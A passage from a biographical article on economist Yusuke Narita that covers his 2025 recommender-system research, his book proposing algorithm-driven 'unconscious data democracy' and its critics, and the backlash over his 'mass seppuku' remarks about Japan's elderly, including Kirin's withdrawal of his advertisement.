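Narita received the Innovators Under 35 award for a broader body of work that, according to MIT Technology Review, included the CyberAgent research. The World Economic Forum also lists a KDDI Contribution Award, without linking it to a project.

### Changing tastes and new products

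Narita's two machine-learning papers of 2025, both written with Saito and Sony staff, address cases where old records predict poorly. The first, *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025), deals with changes in users' tastes. People may want different music at weekends or in winter, so last month's average may not predict next month's. The paper's method gives weight to past records that share a feature with the future date. To predict a Saturday, for example, it can reweight the results of past Saturdays and use a predictive model to adjust for other changes over time.

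Narrower time categories make past records more relevant but leave fewer of them in each, so the method uses the data to determine how finely to divide time. It can't estimate a winter pattern from records that include no winter. In simulations, it was more accurate than existing methods when time patterns were strong and about as accurate when they were weak.

Shimizu and colleagues also tested it on records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, using one month's data to build a recommendation rule for the next. They measured success by how long people watched a video relative to its length. Their rule scored 1.67, against 1.48 for the best existing method. But the scores varied widely across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.63 for the new method, so the advantage is uncertain. The scores were also off-policy estimates, because nobody had used the new rules on the app.

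The second paper deals with products that the old rule has never shown, where ordinary reweighting fails. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) first built a cautious method that looks for a new rule whose performance, even on a low estimate, is above a safety threshold of 95 percent of the old rule's performance. In a simulation with 800 familiar films and 200 new ones, this method never fell below the threshold but hardly ever recommended a new film.

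They then allowed the system to update its rule a few times, with later versions able to use up any safety margin left by earlier ones. If the threshold is 95 points and the first version scores 105, the second needs to score only 85 to keep the average at 95, so it can take more chances on new items. The guarantee therefore applies to the average, and a later version may score below the threshold.

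Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on a task adapted from Wikipedia data, in which a system assigns labels to documents from a set of 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. When the old rule was poor, the system chose new labels 10.8 percent of the time after five rounds of updating and still beat the old rule by 3 percent. Two existing methods fell below the safety threshold in all 30 runs.

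When the old rule was already close to the best possible, the new method chose new labels only 2.4 percent of the time, scored 3 percent below the old rule and missed the threshold in 2 of 30 runs. A much simpler approach, which followed the old rule 95 percent of the time and otherwise picked a new label at random, did better on all three measures.

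## Books, broadcasting and the dispute over his remarks on the elderly

Narita began appearing on Japanese screens while he was testing rules for recommending clothes and adverts. By about 2021 he had a YouTube program in which he talked with politicians. The program came out of his interest in questions such as how democracy affects economies and human life. He told CEI that he had spent much of his career on technical problems and now wanted to return to these "fundamental issues of social science". He also said he worked in so many fields at once partly because he tires quickly of doing only one thing.

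Narita had already told CEI that electing representatives to debate and decide made sense in the 19th and 20th centuries, when data were scarce. As data became plentiful, he said, some people would begin to see elections and parliamentary debate as a waste of time. He said humanity had never tried leaving every choice to data and unconscious decisions, and he expected some countries to try it. He thought Japan would change only after a crisis bigger than the 2011 earthquake or Covid-19, and he wasn't sure it needed to.

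### Online shows and a mass following

Narita also became a guest on news and debate shows, including *ABEMA Prime* on the streaming service ABEMA. He was a regular on a YouTube channel that TV Tokyo and the business newspaper Nikkei ran together, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He also co-hosted an online program with Soichiro Tahara, a veteran television journalist, and Hiroyuki Nishimura, the founder of the anonymous web forum 2channel. On that program he told Tahara that Japan needed a change of generation and that Tahara should lead the way by retiring, according to *Yusuke Narita's comment about "mass suicide of the elderly"*, an article on the magazine site FRIDAY DIGITAL.

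By February 16, 2023, Narita had about 572,000 Twitter followers, according to Arab News Japan's *Yale professor under fire for suggesting Japan's elderly should commit 'mass seppuku'* (2023). He had also appeared on magazine covers and in an energy drink advertisement. The Jerusalem Post's *Yale professor says Japan's old people should kill themselves in mass suicide* described him as virtually unknown outside Japan.

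His Twitter profile carried the motto "What you are told not to say is usually the truth." According to the author's note in his first book, he uses "data, algorithms and poems" to design policy and takes part in news and debate programs in search of a chaotic style of expression.

### *Democracy in the 22nd Century*

SB Creative published that book, *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, in July 2022. The Japanese edition, *22世紀の民主主義*, is a 255-page paperback whose subtitle means "Elections will become algorithms, and politicians will become cats". Narita declares that nothing in Japan will change just because young people vote. He denies that this is cynicism, and argues that young people should put their effort into changing the rules of politics, including those of elections.

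Kazuya Sugitani, a policy scholar at Iwate Prefectural University, summarized and criticized the book's argument in a 2023 review, *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』*. He reported that the book had set sales records in several places. He thought it was better grounded than its breezy, provocative style suggests, with solid references and data.

Narita starts from the finding in *Curse of Democracy* that democracies have done worse than other countries this century, both economically and in the pandemic. He blames the internet and social media rather than voter ignorance, a common explanation among critics of democracy. He argues that opinions now spread in every direction and that elections are too old a method to cope with them.

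He then considers three responses. The first two, fight (闘争) and flight (逃走), have the same pronunciation in Japanese.

- **Fight** means repairing the present system. Narita looks at ways to make politicians and governments perform better, limits on media, electronic voting, and electoral reforms to narrow the gap between generations. The last of these addresses what the Japanese call "silver democracy", in which older voters dominate politics. He sees some value in these reforms but thinks they would leave the basic problem in place.
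- **Flight** means leaving. Rich people already move money to tax havens, and Narita asks whether there could be "democracy havens" as well. He has some sympathy for such experiments, but they leave the problem behind without solving it.
- **Redesign** means replacing elections with another way of finding out what people want, and this is the response he favors.

He calls the new system unconscious data democracy. Algorithms would infer what people want from many kinds of data, including records of what they do when they aren't thinking about politics, and then use evidence to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. If a town's data suggested that residents cared more about shorter hospital waits than new roads, the system would make shorter waits the goal, compare the evidence on extra doctors, longer opening hours and online appointments, and pick whichever worked best. Nobody would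 need to vote or deliberate. Politicians would need no special ability, so they could become mascots, which explains the cats in the subtitle.

No country has let algorithms find out and carry out the wishes of the public, as Narita proposes, so the book's evidence about growth and Covid-19 can't show that it would work. That evidence compares democracies with less democratic countries, and can show at most that democracies have done worse.

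### Can data decide what a country should value?

Sugitani's most important objection concerns the choice of goals. In ordinary evidence-based policymaking, politicians choose an aim and researchers look for the best means of achieving it. Narita criticized this arrangement in a 2019 essay, arguing that it subordinates evidence to whoever holds power. He wanted evidence to shape the aims as well. In the book this idea becomes "evidence-based value judgment", in which analysts use data on people's behavior to learn which issues matter most to them and which decisions they would approve of. Narita expects that removing politicians from the process will remove their biases from the result.

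Sugitani doubts that evidence can settle questions of value. His example is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Whether to revise it depends partly on facts about international security, but also on what kind of country Japan should be and how people understand the Second World War. An algorithm that followed public preference might keep rewriting the constitution, because polls often show the two sides nearly level and a change in the international situation could swing them.

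Narita's approach offers a way to find out what people value, but not how to decide when a country is evenly split over values. Even without politicians, someone would still have to choose which data to count, how to weigh a minority with strong preferences against a majority with weak ones, and how long a shift in public opinion must last before the law changes.

Sugitani also worries about the system's speed. Narita criticizes elections because they can't register what people want in real time and give a skewed picture of it. Sugitani replies that a slow method may have advantages, since a government that sees opinion change every day may be unable to decide anything. He points to the philosopher Hiroki Azuma, who in 2011 proposed using Google's databases to reconstruct Rousseau's general will. Azuma later warned that a general will measured in real time would be unstable. Sugitani accepts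 that careful design might avoid the problem.

Narita's own thesis gives some support to this worry, because it describes New York families who changed their minds about schools after the match. An algorithm for a whole country would also need a good way to handle changes of mind, and that would be harder to design for a constitution than for school places.

Sugitani also makes a philosophical objection. He argues that a society that aims only to satisfy preferences quickly has given up asking what a good life or a good society is. He thinks ordinary democracy has the same weakness because it treats the public will as its own justification. In his view, unconscious data democracy could make this worse, since it would remove elections without fixing the weakness.

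### What he said about the elderly, and where

In December 2021, seven months before the book appeared, Narita was asked on an online broadcast how Japan should deal with the burden of a rapidly aging population. He answered that the only solution seemed clear, and that it was mass suicide or "mass seppuku" of the elderly, referring to the ritual suicide of the samurai. The remark later became better known abroad than any of his research.

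He probably said this on *ABEMA Prime*, though accounts disagree. Global Times and the Singaporean journalist Natalie Teo, in *A 37-year-old Yale Professor is suggesting mass suicide for old people* (2023), both name that program. The Jerusalem Post and Arab News Japan describe an unnamed online news program in late 2021, and The Jerusalem Post specifies that it was Japanese. Two other accounts are probably mistaken. The South China Morning Post's *Japan's Kirin pulls ad for alcoholic drink after economist's past remarks* places the remark on an American news program, and a March 2023 column in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo says he made it to The New York Times in February 2023.

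In 2022 he returned to the subject in a talk to about 20 schoolchildren. When a boy asked him to explain his idea, Narita described a scene from the horror film *Midsommar* in which a Swedish community sends its old people to their deaths. He told the children it was hard to say whether this was good or bad, but that if they thought it was good, they should work to create such a society. This account comes from Arab News Japan and Asia Business Daily's *30s Japanese Professor's Remark 'Elderly Group Suicide as Aging Solution' Faces Backlash*.

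On another broadcast that year, he also said that a discussion of compulsory euthanasia might follow once Japan had approved euthanasia, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Economist Becomes Model for Kirin Brewery, Consumers Launch 'Boycott'... Why?*.

The remarks were already causing him trouble in Japan by January 2023. The Nikkei and TV Tokyo channel was due to close that March, and the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun cited the rediscovery of his comments as one of the reasons. The New York Times reported on the remarks on February 12, and news outlets in several other countries followed.

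### The case against him and his reply

Yuki Honda, a sociologist at the University of Tokyo, described the remarks as "hatred toward the vulnerable". Masato Fujisaki, a columnist for the Japanese edition of Newsweek, rejected the idea that they were just a metaphor. He argued that Narita's fans included people who really thought that the elderly should die and that Japan should cut welfare.

According to The Jerusalem Post, other critics warned that such talk could revive the kind of public feeling that led to Japan's Eugenic Protection Law of 1948. Under that law, doctors sterilized people with hereditary diseases, mental illnesses and intellectual disabilities, in some cases against their will. But some members of parliament thought Narita was opening a necessary debate about pensions and the burden on the young, according to the Segye Ilbo column.

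Narita told The New York Times that others had taken his words out of context, and that he had been talking mainly about the effort to move the oldest people out of leading positions in business and politics and make room for younger ones. He called "mass suicide" and "mass seppuku" "an abstract metaphor". He accepted that he should have been more careful about the phrases' negative connotations, and said he had stopped using them in 2022.

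His defenders also argued that he had been speaking metaphorically. Nishimura accused the newspaper of presenting a metaphor as if Narita had meant it seriously. FRIDAY DIGITAL noted that Narita had also used the phrase "social seppuku" to mean that older people should give up their active roles in society. The translator Tsukasa Shirakawa conceded that the metaphor might be inappropriate but argued that Japan had failed to recover since its bubble economy burst and that young people had suffered as a result. Others accepted that it was a metaphor but still objected. Hanako, a YouTuber and former analyst at an American bank, wrote that some words are unacceptable even as metaphors.

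### Does the metaphor explain what he said?

Narita was already making the point about older leaders before the criticism began. Besides Tahara, he told the veteran politician Ichiro Ozawa to step down, also during an online broadcast. In October 2022 he posted that he had asked Kengo Sakurada, the head of the insurance group SOMPO and of a leading business association, to retire, and that Sakurada had declined. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Yusuke Narita's Always on Fire Strategy* reports both episodes. His explanation also fits well with his comments in 2021, when, according to Asia Business Daily, he followed the remark about mass suicide by saying that people need to step back and that too many keep their places because of past achievements.

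But the question he was answering in 2021 was about the burden of an aging population, and replacing a few hundred elderly executives and politicians would do little to reduce the cost of pensions and health care. On one panel he made the connection to public spending himself. He told the audience that if people like those in front of him committed seppuku one after another, it would be not only "a social security policy" but also the best "Cool Japan" policy, a reference to the government's campaign to promote Japanese culture abroad. Motoko Rich of The New York Times posted the remark on Twitter, and the Indian website DailyO reproduced her post. The remark sounds like a joke, but it is about what old people cost, not who runs companies. The scene from *Midsommar* doesn't fit an argument about retirement either, because the old people in it die.

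The euthanasia statement is the hardest to reconcile with his reply. Euthanasia is a real medical practice that several countries allow, and making it compulsory is not a natural metaphor for making a chairman retire. What he said about it is less certain, because the translations differ:

| Account | What Narita said about compulsory euthanasia |
|---|---|
| Asia Business Daily, 2023 | Japan should discuss it as a future practice |
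| Asia Business Daily, 2024 | Discussion of it may become possible |
| Segye Ilbo | The possibility will come up in discussion |
| South China Morning Post | There is a good chance that it will happen |

In two of these versions he expects a debate, in one he calls for it, and in one he predicts its outcome. He does not recommend in any of them that Japan adopt compulsory euthanasia. He may have meant only to forecast where the argument would go, as he often does with democracy and money, but the forecast is still about ending old people's lives. His reply therefore explains part of what he said in 2021, but not his remarks about euthanasia.

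Yale's website carried a notice that Narita's opinions were his own and not those of the economics department or the university.

### The Kirin advertisement

The remarks drew attention again a year later. On March 4, 2024, the drinks company Kirin began showing advertisements in which Narita promoted Hyoketsu Sugar-Free, a canned alcoholic drink. Kirin had also hired a comedian and a television personality for the campaign, and it wanted Narita, as an economist, to explain the drink's popularity. He argued that people want simple things. The advertisements ran online and in busy stations such as Shibuya in Tokyo.

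A Kirin spokesman told the South China Morning Post that the first complaints arrived on the evening of March 8. Only four people wrote to the customer service center, but more posted negative comments on X. At 7 p.m. that day, Kirin stopped all its digital promotion and most of its outdoor electronic advertisements. It had withdrawn the last social media posts by March 12. Some users called for a boycott, and others pointed out that a welfare foundation linked to Kirin runs projects for the elderly.

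Kirin said publicly that it had considered a range of opinions and made an overall judgment, without mentioning what Narita had said. The spokesman said that in future the company would check a celebrity's past words and actions as well as the text of the advertisement. Narita issued no formal statement. On March 8 he had joked on X that the best way to handle a fire is always to be on fire. Japanese speakers describe an online scandal as going up in flames.

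### Money, talk shows and an arena in Yokohama

Narita was still on television a year after FRIDAY DIGITAL suggested that the affair might drive him off it. By April 2025 he was hosting *Players Before Dawn* (夜明け前のPLAYERS), a talk show with people who are trying to shape Japan's future. It runs on broadcast television, YouTube and its own website. His guests in the 26th episode were student reporters who were interviewing him for Student Newspaper, a Japanese paper. The profile printed with their interview calls him an economist, data scientist, entrepreneur and "third-rate entertainer".

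The interview also covered the ideas in his new book, *Capitalism in the 22nd Century* (22世紀の資本主義, Bungeishunju, 2025). In its subtitle, he predicts that money will eventually become extinct. Narita thinks of money as a rough record of the past. Someone has 10,000 yen because they, or whoever raised them, once did something that others valued, but the note can't show whether it came from charity or fraud. Phones and social media now record people's actions in far more detail, and he expects these records to replace money. A shopper might one day take goods from a supermarket without paying, because their past behavior had earned trust.

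Narita told the students that a data society without money could become dystopian, and he left open whether it would be a good one. Money doesn't record what its holder has done, so anyone who has it can buy things. A shop that judged customers by their records would take that protection away, and the people with the worst records would suffer most. He also expected people to compete less over speed, strength and income and more over how distinctive they are. He compared the change to replacing the footraces at a school sports day with Bon Odori, a communal summer dance.

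By late 2026 his public appearances had moved further toward entertainment. On November 2 the ticketing company Pia announced, in *NewsPicks Presents BLACK or WHITE 大天下獲りフェスティバル２* (2026), that he would join a live talk event at a Yokohama arena on December 5. The event grew out of an online show from the business news service NewsPicks, and Pia promised uncut conversation that could never be streamed. It billed Narita as a self-described "pure white economist". Narita said he had heard the event would be a "BLACK&BLACK" gathering and was trembling with fear.
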